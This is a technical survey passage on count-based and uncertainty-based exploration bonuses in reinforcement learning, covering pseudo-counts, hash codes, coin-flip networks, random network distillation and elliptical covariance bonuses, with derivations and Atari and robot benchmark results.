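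The other result shows that optimism itself can be inefficient, even if the agent computes the upper bound perfectly. The true reward is a linear function without noise, which an agent that knew it was linear could learn from d well-chosen actions. But the agent's class F contains all two-layer networks of width d, including functions that look linear on the data so far and have a high peak at some untested action. An optimistic agent tries that action, finds no peak, and rules out only a tiny share of the candidate functions. It then moves on to the next possible peak, and ends up needing exponentially many samples.

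These are worst cases, and gradient training does not normally produce networks with arbitrary hidden peaks. This is a reason to measure disagreement only among functions that training finds, as an ensemble does, but doing so loses the guarantee of optimism. Dong and colleagues give up optimism altogether and prove only that their algorithm reaches a local maximum.

In *Principled Exploration via Optimistic Bootstrapping and Backward Induction*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2021) call a closed-form bonus impractical for deep Q-networks and instead use the spread of Q-value estimates across an ensemble. Other workarounds address different failures, and few address all of them.

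| Failure | Kind of workaround |
|---|---|
| Exact states almost never recur | Pseudo-counts, counts of similar states grouped together, or counts learned by regression |
| One gradient step changes many estimates | A separate model that only tracks novelty, or an ensemble |
| Features move during training | Frozen or random features, a new matrix each episode, or recomputation from stored data |
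| The matrix is too large | Last-layer features, or an ensemble that approximates the elliptical bonus |
| The bound behind β fails, and the width is too hard to compute | Disagreement within an ensemble or between random reweightings of the data, with β tuned by experiment |

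## Pseudo-counts from density models and hash tables

Exact screen images rarely recur, so a useful count for a new frame must include the agent's visits to similar frames. Bellemare and colleagues train a density model on the frames the agent sees, then measure how much one more training step on a frame raises the probability the model assigns to it. The proportional rise is large for an unfamiliar frame and close to zero for a familiar one. They convert this rise into a pseudo-count, a number on the same scale as a visit count. Hashing is a cruder method that gives similar states the same code and keeps a table of how often each code occurs.

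### From probabilities to counts

Let ρ(s) be the probability that the density model assigns to state s after training on everything the agent has seen. Let ρ′(s) be the probability after one more training step on s itself. If the model were just a table of visit counts, then after N visits to s in n steps these would be N/n and (N+1)/(n+1). Bellemare and colleagues assume that any density model behaves as if it contained such a table, with an unknown pseudo-count N̂(s) and an unknown total n̂:

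ρ(s) = N̂(s)/n̂,  ρ′(s) = (N̂(s)+1)/(n̂+1)

The first equation gives n̂ = N̂/ρ. Substituting this into the second and solving for N̂ gives

N̂(s) = ρ(s)(1 − ρ′(s)) / (ρ′(s) − ρ(s))

The bonus is then β/√N̂(s), as in MBIE-EB. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) applies the formula to a model of four possible observations, each with an initial count of one. If the agent has seen one of them three times in ten steps, then ρ = 4/14, ρ′ = 5/15 and N̂ = 4, which is the three real visits plus the initial count.

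The pseudo-count is negative if ρ′ is smaller than ρ, so the formula requires a *learning-positive* model, which never assigns a lower probability to a state after training on it. If training on s leaves the probability of s unchanged, the pseudo-count is infinite and the bonus is zero.

The probability of a whole image is a product of many pixel probabilities and is usually too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so in practice the agent works with logarithms. The *prediction gain* is PG = ln ρ′(s) − ln ρ(s). When ρ′ is close to zero, the factor 1 − ρ′ hardly matters, and the formula simplifies to

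N̂(s) ≈ 1/(e^PG − 1)

A prediction gain of 0.1 corresponds to a pseudo-count of about 9.5, and a gain of 0.01 to about 99.5. In the example with four observations, the approximation gives 6 instead of 4, because ρ′ is as large as a third.

Using the prediction gain itself as the bonus would be simpler, but Bellemare and colleagues proved that it is never larger than 1/N̂, and Kolter and Ng showed that a bonus shrinking this fast can end exploration too early. On 60 Atari games, Bellemare and colleagues found that 1/√N̂, 1/N̂ and the prediction gain performed about equally well after 50 million frames, but 1/√N̂ was ahead after 200 million.

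### The first tests, on Atari games

The density model in these experiments was CTS (context tree switching), which learns quickly because it is built on counts. It shrinks each frame to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey. At each location it predicts the pixel's shade from up to four neighbours, and it multiplies the 1,764 predictions to get ρ.

Bellemare and colleagues first checked the pseudo-counts on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The chicken waited for 250,000 frames, moved up for the next 250,000, and repeated the cycle. They tracked the pseudo-counts of two events, the chicken standing at its start position and reaching the top of the screen. By the end, the real counts were about 140,000 and 1,285.

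The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero the first time it happened. Both pseudo-counts grew roughly in proportion to the real counts, and the rarer event always had the lower value, even though the cars were in different places each time. However, the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts, and the ratio between them didn't match the ratio between the real counts. If every pseudo-count is a hundredth of the real count, every bonus is ten times too large, and dividing β by ten fixes that, but no choice of β can fix an error that differs from state to state.

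They then trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which predicts the value of each action, on five games that ε-greedy agents explore poorly. The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂+0.01), where the 0.01 caps the bonus at 0.5 for a completely new frame. The agent also used mixed Monte Carlo updates, which pass rewards back to earlier steps faster. The bonus helped most in *Venture* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. To leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open a door. Within 50 million frames, the agent visited 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level with the bonus and two without it. The agent with the bonus had an average score of 2,461 after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million, the highest published score at the time.

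*Montezuma's Revenge* became a standard test of exploration. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) point out in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that later methods may be overfitted to the game.

### Why the learning rate matters

A density model can be accurate and still give useless pseudo-counts. Consider a model that stores one probability per state. After each step, it moves every probability a fixed fraction α of the way towards 1 for the state it has just seen and towards 0 for all others. One more training step on s gives

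ρ′ = (1−α)ρ + α

so ρ′ − ρ = α(1−ρ) and 1 − ρ′ = (1−α)(1−ρ). In the formula for the pseudo-count, the factor 1−ρ cancels, leaving

N̂ = ρ(1−α)/α

N̂ doesn't depend on how long the agent has been training. With α = 0.001 and a state that takes up 1% of the agent's time, N̂ stays near 10. After a million steps, the agent has visited that state 10,000 times, so the bonus should be 0.01β. It is still about 0.32β, and more visits won't reduce it.

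In effect, the model reflects only about the last 1/α = 1,000 steps, 1% of which were visits to this state. If the agent then stays away from the state for 5,000 steps, the pseudo-count falls from 10 to less than 0.07, and the state looks almost new.

If the step size is 1/n instead, where n is the number of steps so far, the model reproduces the real counts exactly. Bellemare and colleagues also consider a step size that shrinks more slowly, as n^(−2/3). The probabilities still converge to the right values, but after a million steps the state with 10,000 real visits has a pseudo-count of only about 100. Pseudo-counts grow as fast as real counts only if the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

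### A neural density model and its compromises

CTS is a weak image model compared with neural networks. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) replaced it with PixelCNN, a convolutional network that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it in reading order. The paper lists six conflicting requirements. The first three in the table below come from the theory of pseudo-counts, and the rest come from the practicalities of training a network inside an agent.

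| Requirement | What the PixelCNN agent does | What this gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Train once on each frame, in the order the agent sees them | Makes one update per frame | The stability of training on shuffled data |
| Prediction gain falls as 1/n | Multiplies the gain by 0.1/√n | Pseudo-counts that grow in proportion to visits |
| The model is learning-positive | Sets negative gains to zero | Any bonus for those frames, even if they are new |
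| Train on random minibatches of varied data | Does without minibatches | Repeated use of each frame |
| Follow a learning-rate schedule that suits the network | Keeps the rate constant at 0.001 | A gain that vanishes for familiar frames |
| Low cost per step | Uses 2 residual blocks with 16 feature maps, not 15 with 128 | Some accuracy of the image model |

With minor tuning, the network learned about as reliably from the agent's frames in order as from shuffled frames. Training in order also saves computation, because the update that produces ρ′ is one the model needs anyway, so the agent doesn't have to undo it. Adding minibatch updates would have disturbed the optimiser, which keeps running averages of its recent updates.

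The learning rate was harder to reconcile with the theory. Ostrovski and colleagues trained the model on a million frames with several schedules, and the lowest error came from either a constant rate of 0.001 or one that fell as 1/√n. They chose the constant rate because it was less sensitive to its starting value. As in the example with constant α, the prediction gain of a familiar frame then never falls to zero. They therefore shrink the gain artificially and compute

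N̂(s) = 1/(exp(0.1·n^(−1/2)·max(PG, 0)) − 1)

where n is the number of model updates so far. The agent then adds 1/√N̂ to the reward and clips the total to between −1 and 1.

The artificial decay depends on the total number of updates, n, not on visits to the particular state. For a prediction gain of 1, the bonus is about 0.032 after 10,000 updates and 0.01 after a million. An agent that discovers a new room late in training therefore gets a smaller bonus than it would for an equally surprising room early on. With a constant gain, the pseudo-count grows in proportion to √n, while the real count of a regularly visited state grows in proportion to n.

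Clipping the gain at zero also gives any frame with a negative gain an infinite pseudo-count, and therefore no bonus. A negative gain can occur when the optimiser overshoots, which is weak evidence of how familiar the frame is.

Despite these compromises, the PixelCNN agent reached a higher maximum score than the CTS agent in 52 of 57 Atari games. Many of these are easy games in which a bonus mostly hinders learning, and the PixelCNN bonus did less harm there because it was smaller and smoother. Results on hard games with few rewards were mixed. PixelCNN scored much higher in *Venture* (1,356 against 82) and *Private Eye* (15,807 against 8,359), but CTS scored higher in *Montezuma's Revenge* (3,706 against 2,514). These scores are averages of only three runs.

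Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that the lasting gain can even help, because large changes, such as entering another room, keep producing a bonus and so give the agent milestones to return to. In one episode of *Montezuma's Revenge*, though, the agent kept returning to one side of a room where there was no reward. When they increased the factor from 0.1 to 1 or 10, some runs reached record scores, but performance could become unstable. If the bonus is so large that it is clipped almost everywhere, it becomes nearly constant and no longer guides exploration.

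PixelCNN pseudo-counts are poor estimates of real counts. Lobel and colleagues compared them with exact counts in a 42-by-42 grid that the agent saw only as images. After 100,000 steps, the PixelCNN bonuses were on the wrong scale, and cells visited once got the same bonus as cells visited 25 times. Exact counts would have made the bonus for cells visited once five times as large as the bonus for cells visited 25 times. Density models also take a lot of computation to train and continually update, which *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives as a reason for using counts learned by regression instead.

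### Counting hash codes

Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, count without a density model. They convert each state s into a code of k bits,

code(s) = sign(A·g(s))

where g(s) is a list of D numbers that describes the state, such as its pixels, and A is a k-by-D matrix of random numbers drawn once from a normal distribution. Each row of A defines a random plane through the origin, and the corresponding bit records which side of the plane the state is on. Similar states are on the same side of most planes, so they often get the same code. This method is called SimHash.

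A table stores n(code), the number of times each code has occurred. When the agent visits a state, it computes the state's code, adds 1 to the corresponding entry and receives the bonus β/√n(code). This requires no training, and old entries remain valid as long as g is fixed. *CDE* (2025) applies the same method to the internal states of a language model.

Tang and colleagues count states and found no significant gain from counting state-action pairs instead. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) needs counts for each action, so it keeps a separate set for each one and uses the same code in all of them.

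The code length k determines how finely the hash table distinguishes between states. If the angle between two state vectors is θ degrees, they agree on any one bit with probability 1 − θ/180, and on all k bits with probability (1 − θ/180)^k. The table below gives this probability for two states 1 degree apart, and the average scores Tang and colleagues obtained in two Atari games after 50 million steps. They reduced β in proportion to the increase in k, because longer codes lead to lower counts and larger bonuses.

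| Code length k | Chance that states 1° apart share a code | Score in *Frostbite* | Score in *Venture* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | – | 2,869 | 121 |
| 16 | 91% | 3,326 | 0 |
| 64 | 70% | 4,029 | 218 |
| 128 | 49% | 3,932 | 142 |
| 256 | 24% | 4,683 | 263 |
| 512 | 6% | 1,117 | 306 |

A 16-bit code has only 65,536 possible values, so states that matter for the game end up sharing one. With 512 bits, the code in *Frostbite* changes with trivial details of the image, so almost every frame looks new. In *Venture*, however, 512 bits gave the best score, so the best length depends on the game.

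### What the code should leave out

Codes computed from raw pixels reflect visual similarity, which may have little to do with the task. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with pixel codes scored zero. Tang and colleagues then built a code by hand from the game's memory, including the agent's position and the room number, and the agent scored 5,661. When they added the positions of enemies in the first two rooms, the score fell to 1,672. Every movement of an enemy produced a new code, so the agent could collect bonuses by watching enemies from a distance and had less reason to enter other rooms.

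A hand-built code requires knowledge of the game, so Tang and colleagues also tried learning the code with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They rounded the activations of a middle layer to 0 or 1 and used SimHash to shorten the resulting 256 bits to 64. The problem of moving features returns because the autoencoder keeps training. A familiar state can get a new code, leaving its count under the old one. To limit this, they added a term to the training loss that pushes the activations towards 0 or 1, so that small changes rarely flip a bit. Shorter codes and slower training also help. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent using the learned code scored 75, compared with 3,439 for the pseudo-count agent. The pseudo-count agent used a different learning algorithm that reuses old experience, so the gap isn't due to the counts alone.

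### Merging and splitting errors

Any approximate counting method can merge different states, which makes counts too high and bonuses too low, or split states that are effectively the same, which does the opposite.

In *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction*, Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018) analysed how errors in the counts affect MBIE-EB. Counts that are too low slow learning. If they are a quarter of their true size, the bonus doubles and the bound on the number of poor steps becomes four times as large. Counts that are too high can break the guarantee, but multiplying β by a large enough factor restores it if the overestimate has a known limit.

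They also found that pseudo-counts can be too high even when merging the states is reasonable. Suppose a density model treats ten states as one group and divides the group's probability equally among them. After 100 steps, 90 of them in the group, each state has ρ = 0.09. One more visit raises this to only 91/1,010, or about 0.0901, because the ten states share the increase. The pseudo-count formula gives a larger count when the rise is smaller, so it gives N̂ ≈ 827 after only 100 steps. Ali Taïga and colleagues derive a corrected formula that gives the group's real count of 90, but it needs two updates of the density model per step. In their gridworld experiment, the correction made no significant difference.

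Hash counts avoid this error, since the table stores the group's real count. But all states in a group get the same bonus, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to explore within the group. Ali Taïga and colleagues tested this in a grid of nine rooms, with a density model that treated each room as one group. Early on, the agent earned more reward than one with exact counts, because it didn't have to try every action in every cell. But it needed frequent random actions to explore inside each room, and at some settings it failed completely.

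Hash tables can also merge different codes to save memory. Tang and colleagues used six arrays of about a million entries each. Each visit adds 1 to one entry in every array, and the agent uses the smallest of those six entries as the count. Different codes can share an entry, so this method can overestimate a count but never underestimate it. If the entries are spread evenly, a new code has about a 6% chance of a count above zero after a million different codes have been counted, and a 96% chance after five million. In their test on *Frostbite*, much larger arrays gave nearly the same bonuses, and an exact table, which stores each code separately, took 2.7 times as much computation.

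Methods that count neighbours instead of codes face a similar trade-off. *SUN* (2026) estimates the count of a point from the number of stored points within a fixed radius. If the radius is very small or very large, almost every point has the same low or high count, respectively, and the counts stop guiding exploration. Counts from a grid with 50 bins per dimension led to better coverage in almost all environments tested.

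### Hash counts as a baseline in 2026

In *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning*, Radji and Maillard (2026) compared RFIG, their bonus based on random features, with hash counts that use a learned autoencoder code. They tested both on simple control problems, simulated robots with sparse rewards, mazes and miniature Atari games, with 32 runs per method. The hash counts gave inconsistent results across environments, and Radji and Maillard rate them as highly sensitive to settings.

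They used common default settings for every method instead of tuning them for each environment, which they say would probably have improved the hash counts. The results therefore don't show how well the method can perform when tuned. But the rating agrees with what Tang and colleagues found in *Frostbite*, where the agent read the game's memory instead of the screen. With 256-bit codes, its average score over 30 runs was 7,849 at β = 0.2 and 374 at β = 1.6, slightly below the 397 it scored with no bonus.

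## Counts learned by regression: coin flips and random networks

Lobel and colleagues estimate counts without a density model or a hash code. They train a Coin Flip Network (CFN) to predict a random flip, +1 or −1, drawn at each visit to a state. Its best prediction for a state is the average of the flips drawn there. This average tends to get closer to zero as visits increase, so the size of the output indicates how often the state has been visited. Random network distillation (RND), an older and more popular method, also trains a network on random targets, but its targets are fixed and its bonus is the prediction error.

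### How coin flips count visits

CFN computes its bonus in three steps.

1. Each time the agent visits a state s, it flips d coins, writes the results as a vector c of +1s and −1s, and stores the pair (s, c).
2. A network f, which maps a state to d numbers, trains on the stored pairs to minimise the squared error ‖c − f(s)‖².
3. The bonus is √(‖f(s)‖²/d), which estimates 1/√N(s).

If the same state appears with several different labels, the output with the lowest squared error is their mean. After N visits, each of the d outputs should therefore be z = (x₁ + … + x_N)/N, where the x's are N independent flips. The expected square of z is

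E[z²] = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[xᵢxⱼ] = N/N² = 1/N

The N terms with i = j are all 1, because the square of a flip is always 1. The other terms average to zero, because the product of two independent flips is as likely to be −1 as +1.

For a state with 16 visits, 1/N is 0.0625 and the correct bonus is 0.25. With one coin flip per visit, ten +1s and six −1s give z = 0.25, which equals the correct bonus. But about one time in five, there are eight of each, so z = 0, the estimated count is infinite and the bonus disappears. The standard deviation of z² is √(2/N² − 2/N³), or 0.086 here, which is larger than the 0.0625 that z² estimates. Flipping d coins per visit gives d independent estimates, and averaging them divides the standard deviation by √d.

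| Coins per visit | Standard deviation of the estimate of 1/16 | Counts within one standard deviation | Bonuses within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.086 | 7 to infinity | 0 to 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.019 | 12 to 23 | 0.21 to 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 14 to 19 | 0.23 to 0.27 |

Lobel and colleagues used 20 coins in all their experiments, which gives the bonus a relative error of about 16%. More visits don't reduce this error, because the noise shrinks at the same rate as 1/N. There is no noise on the first visit. Other labels with mean 0 and variance 1, such as Gaussian noise, would also work, but coin flips give the estimate with the lowest variance.

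If f is linear in a feature vector φ, the expected squared output is φᵀ(Σφφᵀ)⁻¹φ. This is the square of the elliptical bonus with β = 1 and λ = 0, so CFN amounts to an elliptical bonus whose features the network learns.

### What CFN still needs

CFN can use any architecture and train on shuffled minibatches because, unlike a density model, it does not have to output normalised probabilities, be learning-positive or train exactly once on each visit. It does have other requirements.

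Each visit must keep the same coin-flip labels throughout training. If the code flips new coins whenever it samples a state for training, the network averages more and more flips, and its output shrinks towards zero even for a state visited only once. The bonus then fades without the program raising an error.

Storing the labels takes memory. Lobel and colleagues kept a buffer of the last million visits in most tasks and the last 20 million in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where they reserved 160 GB of memory instead of the usual 16 GB. A buffer of 5 million visits also performed well there. If the buffer is too short, familiar states drop out of it and later look new again.

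A state unlike the training data should get a high bonus, but the basic method can give it a low one. In the linear example with nine visits to φ = (1,0), suppose the weights start at zero. The second weight never receives a gradient, so the output for the unvisited (0,1) stays at zero and its estimated count is infinite. Lobel and colleagues fix this by adding the output of a second, frozen network with random weights, scaled so that its squared outputs average 1. Where the trained part outputs zero, the total has a mean square of about 1, so the state starts with a pseudo-count of about 1. This random prior serves the same purpose as λ in the covariance matrix.

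Finally, the network has to train enough on rare states. Under uniform sampling, a state with 100 visits appears in minibatches 100 times as often as a state with one. CFN therefore samples visits with a priority that averages the current estimate of 1/N with the reciprocal of the number of times the visit has been used for training. All visits to a state share the first term, and the second soon shrinks toward zero, so the priorities change how fast the network learns but not the answer it converges to.

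Without the prior and the priorities, the bonuses were still accurate for states with more than five visits, but wrong for the newest states, which matter most for exploration. In another test, Lobel and colleagues kept the prior but replaced every coin flip with zero. Many states seen once had high bonuses, while states seen more than once had almost none. The prior can mark a state as new, but the coin flips are needed to make the bonus fall as 1/√N.

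### Accuracy and results

CFN's bonuses were close to the true 1/√N after 100,000 steps in the 42-by-42 grid, where PixelCNN gave the same bonus to cells visited once and cells visited 25 times. RND's bonuses followed the right trend but were much more scattered, and they fell too fast for cells with many visits. The ranking was the same in a taxi game that the agent saw as images. A random policy visited about 900 different states in a small version of the game and 6,500 in a larger one.

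Lobel and colleagues then tested CFN on nine exploration tasks with sparse rewards: eight simulated robot tasks and *Montezuma's Revenge*. They ran three of the robot tasks, in which an arm pushes, slides or lifts an object, at three levels of difficulty. CFN beat RND in six of these nine versions and tied in one. It also beat RND in four of the other five robot tasks, which were a maze for a four-legged robot and four tasks for a robotic hand. Its lead was largest on the two hardest, where the same learning algorithm without a bonus never found a reward. These results average nine runs each. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, CFN, RND and PixelCNN performed about equally well.

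CFN is therefore a good general-purpose choice when states are lists of numbers or simple images. But the evidence that more accurate counts lead to higher scores is weaker than the evidence that the counts are accurate. *Count Counts* (2025) and *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* also apply CFN to reasoning by language models.

### Random network distillation

RND uses two networks. The target network has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The predictor trains on the agent's observations to reproduce those numbers. The bonus is the predictor's squared error, which tends to be smaller for observations like those in the training data. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, first checked this on handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit.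 The more examples of that digit the training set contained, the lower the predictor's error on new images of it.

Earlier methods rewarded an agent for errors in predicting what would happen next. An agent trained this way can get stuck in front of anything random, such as a television showing static, because its predictions never improve. In RND, the target is a fixed function of the observation, and a predictor of the same design can represent it, so the error can in principle fall to zero. Burda and colleagues compared the two bonuses in *Montezuma's Revenge*, with actions that sometimes repeated at random. The agent with the next-step bonus moved back and forth between two rooms, because it could not predict whether the next step would take it across the boundary. It scored 400, while the RND agent scored 8,152. An agent without a bonus scored 2,497, and an average human scores 4,753.

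That took nearly 2 billion frames, at least ten times as many as the pseudo-count agents used. Results varied in other games. In *Venture*, RND scored 1,859 and the agent without a bonus scored 0. In *Pitfall!*, neither found any positive reward.

RND depends heavily on the scale of its inputs. The target's weights are frozen and cannot adapt, so if a game's observations barely vary, the target may output nearly the same numbers for all of them. Burda and colleagues subtract a running mean from each input, divide by a running standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. They also divide the bonus by the running standard deviation of the total bonus the agent collects, so the bonus's absolute size has no fixed meaning.

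### Why the RND error is not a count

Suppose the predictor trains on a single state with a small step size η, and its gradient there has squared length k. Each step then removes a fixed fraction of the error, so after t steps

error = initial error × (1 − ηk)ᵗ

With ηk = 0.01 and one step per visit, the squared error falls to 13% of its starting value after 100 visits and to about two billionths after 1,000. A count bonus would fall to 10% and 3% after the same numbers of visits. RND's initial error also differs between states by chance, so two states with equal counts can have different bonuses.

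With many states, training on one also changes the error at others, so the rate of decay depends on the learning rate, the architecture, the number of training steps and how similar the states are. When Burda and colleagues ran more copies of the game in parallel, they trained the predictor on a smaller share of the data so that the bonus would not disappear sooner. They used a quarter of the data with 128 copies and 1/32 with 1,024.

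*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the error when the networks are infinitely wide and trained to convergence. In this limit, the error is zero at every state in the training data, whether the agent visited it once or a thousand times. At other states, the expected squared error equals, up to a constant factor, the variance across an ensemble of networks trained from different random initializations.

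This is a real measure of uncertainty, but it treats one observation as enough to determine a state's value. That is correct in a deterministic world, but if rewards or transitions are random, the agent has to return many times, and a fully trained RND gives it no bonus for doing so. The experiments of Lobel and colleagues fit this explanation. RND matched CFN in the grid when actions always worked, but CFN did better as they replaced more of the agent's actions with random ones. CFN also did better than RND in *Montezuma's Revenge* when actions repeated at random more often than usual.

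### Attempts to turn distillation error into a count

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, combine RND with the idea behind CFN. Their method, distributional RND (DRND), has several fixed target networks, ten in most experiments. At each visit it picks one at random and uses its output as the label. After N visits, the best prediction f is the average of the N labels. Let μ be the mean of the targets' outputs for that state and σ² their variance. Since f² has expected value μ² + σ²/N, the quantity

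y = (f² − μ²)/σ²

has expected value 1/N. The bonus is 0.9‖f − μ‖² + 0.1√y. The first term behaves like RND and matters most early on, and the second is meant to take over as visits accumulate. Replacing the targets with +1 and −1 and keeping only the second term gives CFN.

On average, y equals 1/N exactly, but it can be very noisy. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, calculate its variance for normally distributed targets as 2/N² + 4μ²/(Nσ²). If μ = σ and N = 100, the standard deviation for each output is 0.2, or 20 times 1/N. Yang and colleagues prove that the variance vanishes as N grows, but the standard deviation falls only as 1/√N, more slowly than 1/N. Averaging over hundreds of outputs reduces the noise, but y for a single output is often negative and then has no real square root.

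On small artificial datasets, DRND's bonuses were closer to 1/√N than RND's, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) of 0.048 for DRND and 0.095 for RND. DRND also outscored CFN on most robot tasks, but this was not a fair test of CFN, because Yang and colleagues used PPO, a learning algorithm that discards its data after each round of updates, and ran CFN without its replay buffer and prioritised sampling.

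Random distribution distillation (RDD), from Fang and colleagues, removes the noisy term. It draws labels from a normal distribution whose mean μ is the output of a fixed random network and whose variance σ² is constant. In effect, these are CFN's random labels plus a fixed random function. RDD measures (f − μ)²/σ² instead of y. This quantity also has expected value 1/N, and its variance is only 2/N², almost as low as for coin flips.

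The actual bonus is the mean of (f − μ)² over the outputs, which shrinks as 1/N rather than 1/√N, so exploration can end too early. The trained predictor also differs from the exact average of the labels. Fang and colleagues show only that the bonus is at most σ²/N plus a term for that difference, so it could still be far too low.

The theory behind both methods assumes one equally weighted label per visit, but the published algorithms draw labels during training and do not store them with the visits. A predictor that moves a fraction α of the way towards a fresh label at each update keeps a moving average, as the density model with a constant learning rate did. Its estimate of 1/N levels off at α/(2−α), so with α = 0.01 the estimated count never exceeds about 199.

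In tests by Fang and colleagues, RDD scored best or tied for best in 11 of 12 tasks. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it scored 8,239, against 6,829 for DRND and 5,494 for RND. They did not test CFN, so it is unclear whether RDD improves on that simpler method. They also found that a mean of μ = 1 worked better than 0 or 0.5. An untrained predictor outputs roughly zero, so with μ = 1 a new state starts with a bonus near 1, much as it does with CFN's random prior.

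### Why underfitting has opposite effects in the two methods

Undertraining makes CFN's bonus too small, so states look familiar, and RND's bonus too large, so they look new. CFN's bonus is the size of the network's output, which starts near zero if there is no prior. If the agent has visited a state once and training has moved the output halfway to its label, the mean squared output is 0.25, so the estimated count is 4 instead of 1. RND's bonus is the remaining prediction error. When training has moved the predictor's output halfway to its target, the squared error is still a quarter of its initial value, whereas full training would have brought it to zero.

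The same happens when a network is too small to give different states different outputs. If CFN gives the same output for 100 states that were each visited once, it averages the coin flips from all of them, and each state gets a count of about 100. An RND predictor with this limitation can only output the average of the 100 targets, so its error stays high no matter how often the agent revisits those states.

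| Problem | CFN bonus | RND bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Training stops short of the labels | Too low, or too high where the prior still dominates | Too high |
| The network cannot tell states apart | Too low | Too high |
| The network fits too well | Too high: it memorises the flips of each frame | Too low: it copies the target even on unseen states |
| Old states drop out of the training data | Too high | Too high |

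Underfitting is more dangerous in CFN than in RND, because it can make a rarely visited state look familiar, and the agent may never return to it. An underfitted RND predictor wastes the agent's time on extra visits, but those visits provide more training data. More training does not always help CFN, though, because two frames of the same room usually differ by a few pixels, and a network that fit every frame perfectly would give each a count of 1.

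CFN's training loss hardly reflects any of this. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of exactly 1 per coin, while a perfect fit has an expected loss of 1 minus the ratio of distinct states to visits. In the smaller taxi game, with about 900 states in 200,000 visits, that is 0.9955. Tracking the bonus at a state whose true count is known, such as a fixed starting position, is more useful. If the agent visits that position only once per episode, CFN's bonus there should fall as one over the square root of the number of episodes in the buffer, to within about 16% with 20 coins. RND's error there should fall close to zero and stay there. It is also useful to check a set of frames that the agent has never reached, where both bonuses should stay high.

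## Covariance bonuses on learned, frozen or random features

In the elliptical bonus β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), the choice of feature vector φ determines which states count as new. If the features encode an on-screen clock, for example, a familiar room can keep counting as new. The features also determine how large Λ is and whether its old entries stay valid.

| Source of φ | Do old entries in Λ go out of date? | Sign of trouble |
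|---|---|---|
| Gradients of the whole network | Yes, unless the network is extremely wide | With a diagonal matrix, tried and untried options get similar bonuses |
| Last hidden layer | Yes, while the network trains | Bonuses of familiar states jump after training |
| A network that predicts the agent's actions | Not if Λ restarts every episode | The agent repeats actions with visible but useless effects |
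| Random cosine functions | Only if the scaling of the inputs changes | Almost every state looks new, or almost none does |
| Disagreements within an ensemble | Not if Λ restarts with every planned sequence | The bonus is near its minimum in places the agent has never been |

### Gradients of the whole network

Zhou, Li and Gu (2019), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, use every weight of a network to define the features. Their algorithm, NeuralUCB, works on contextual bandits, as LinUCB does. A network f predicts the reward of each option x, and g(x) is the gradient of f with respect to all the weights. The agent picks the option with the highest value of

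f(x) + γ√(g(x)ᵀZ⁻¹g(x)/m),  Z = λI + Σ ggᵀ/m

where m is the width of the hidden layers. Z plays the part of Λ, and γ plays the part of β. After each round the agent adds the gradient of the chosen option to Z, and it retrains the network on all its data at regular intervals.

Gradients are a natural choice because a small change Δ in the weights changes the output by about gᵀΔ. As long as the weights stay close to their starting values, the network is nearly linear in Δ, with features g, and the theory of linear bandits applies. Zhou and colleagues prove that in a wide enough network, some set of weights near the start fits the true average rewards, and that training keeps the weights nearby. The regret is then Õ(d̃√T) for any bounded reward function. The *effective dimension* d̃ measures how many independent directions the gradients span. It is small if the options resemble each other.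 If they have almost nothing in common, d̃ grows nearly as fast as the number of options seen, and the bound exceeds T.

One step of the proof requires the network width m to be at least of order T⁷, which is 10²⁸ units for 10,000 rounds. The experiments used 20 units for 10,000 rounds and 100 units for 15,000. Zhou and colleagues say the requirement is probably not tight and that they did not try to meet it. At the widths used in the experiments, the gradients can change a great deal during training, but the algorithm never recomputes the old terms in Z.

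In a test on handwritten digits, the network had 784,100 weights, so storing the full matrix Z would have taken about 2.5 terabytes. Zhou and colleagues kept only its diagonal, which has one number per weight.

Keeping only the diagonal of Λ can remove information the bonus depends on. Suppose λ = 1 and the agent makes nine visits with φ = (1,1)/√2. Each visit adds 0.5 to all four entries of Λ, so the diagonal entries become 5.5 and the off-diagonal entries 4.5. With β = 1, the full matrix gives a bonus of 0.316 in the visited direction and 1 in the unvisited direction (1,−1)/√2, while the diagonal alone gives 0.426 for both. A diagonal matrix is exact for one-hot features, but a network's gradients overlap heavily. For example, when a ReLU unit is off, the gradients of all its input weights are zero at once.

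NeuralUCB had much lower regret than LinUCB on three artificial reward functions and four classification datasets, averaged over ten runs. The same network with ε-greedy exploration had regret between the two. Zhou and colleagues also tested a variant that freezes the gradient features at their starting values and fits the rewards by ridge regression. It is closest to the theory and has a comparable regret bound, but it did worse than ε-greedy exploration with a trained network, so learning good features mattered more in these tests than having a well-founded bonus.

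### The last hidden layer

The activations of the last hidden layer give a much smaller matrix. If the network has finished training, the agent can treat these activations as fixed features, and Λ stays exact. But a network trained for another purpose may ignore differences that matter in the new task, and more data will not correct this.

If the network keeps training, the agent has to recompute Λ from stored data, restart it, or refit it to the new features. Zahavy and Mannor refit it with a method they call likelihood matching. They train the network in phases, so the features stay fixed between phases, and the agent refits Λ after each phase.

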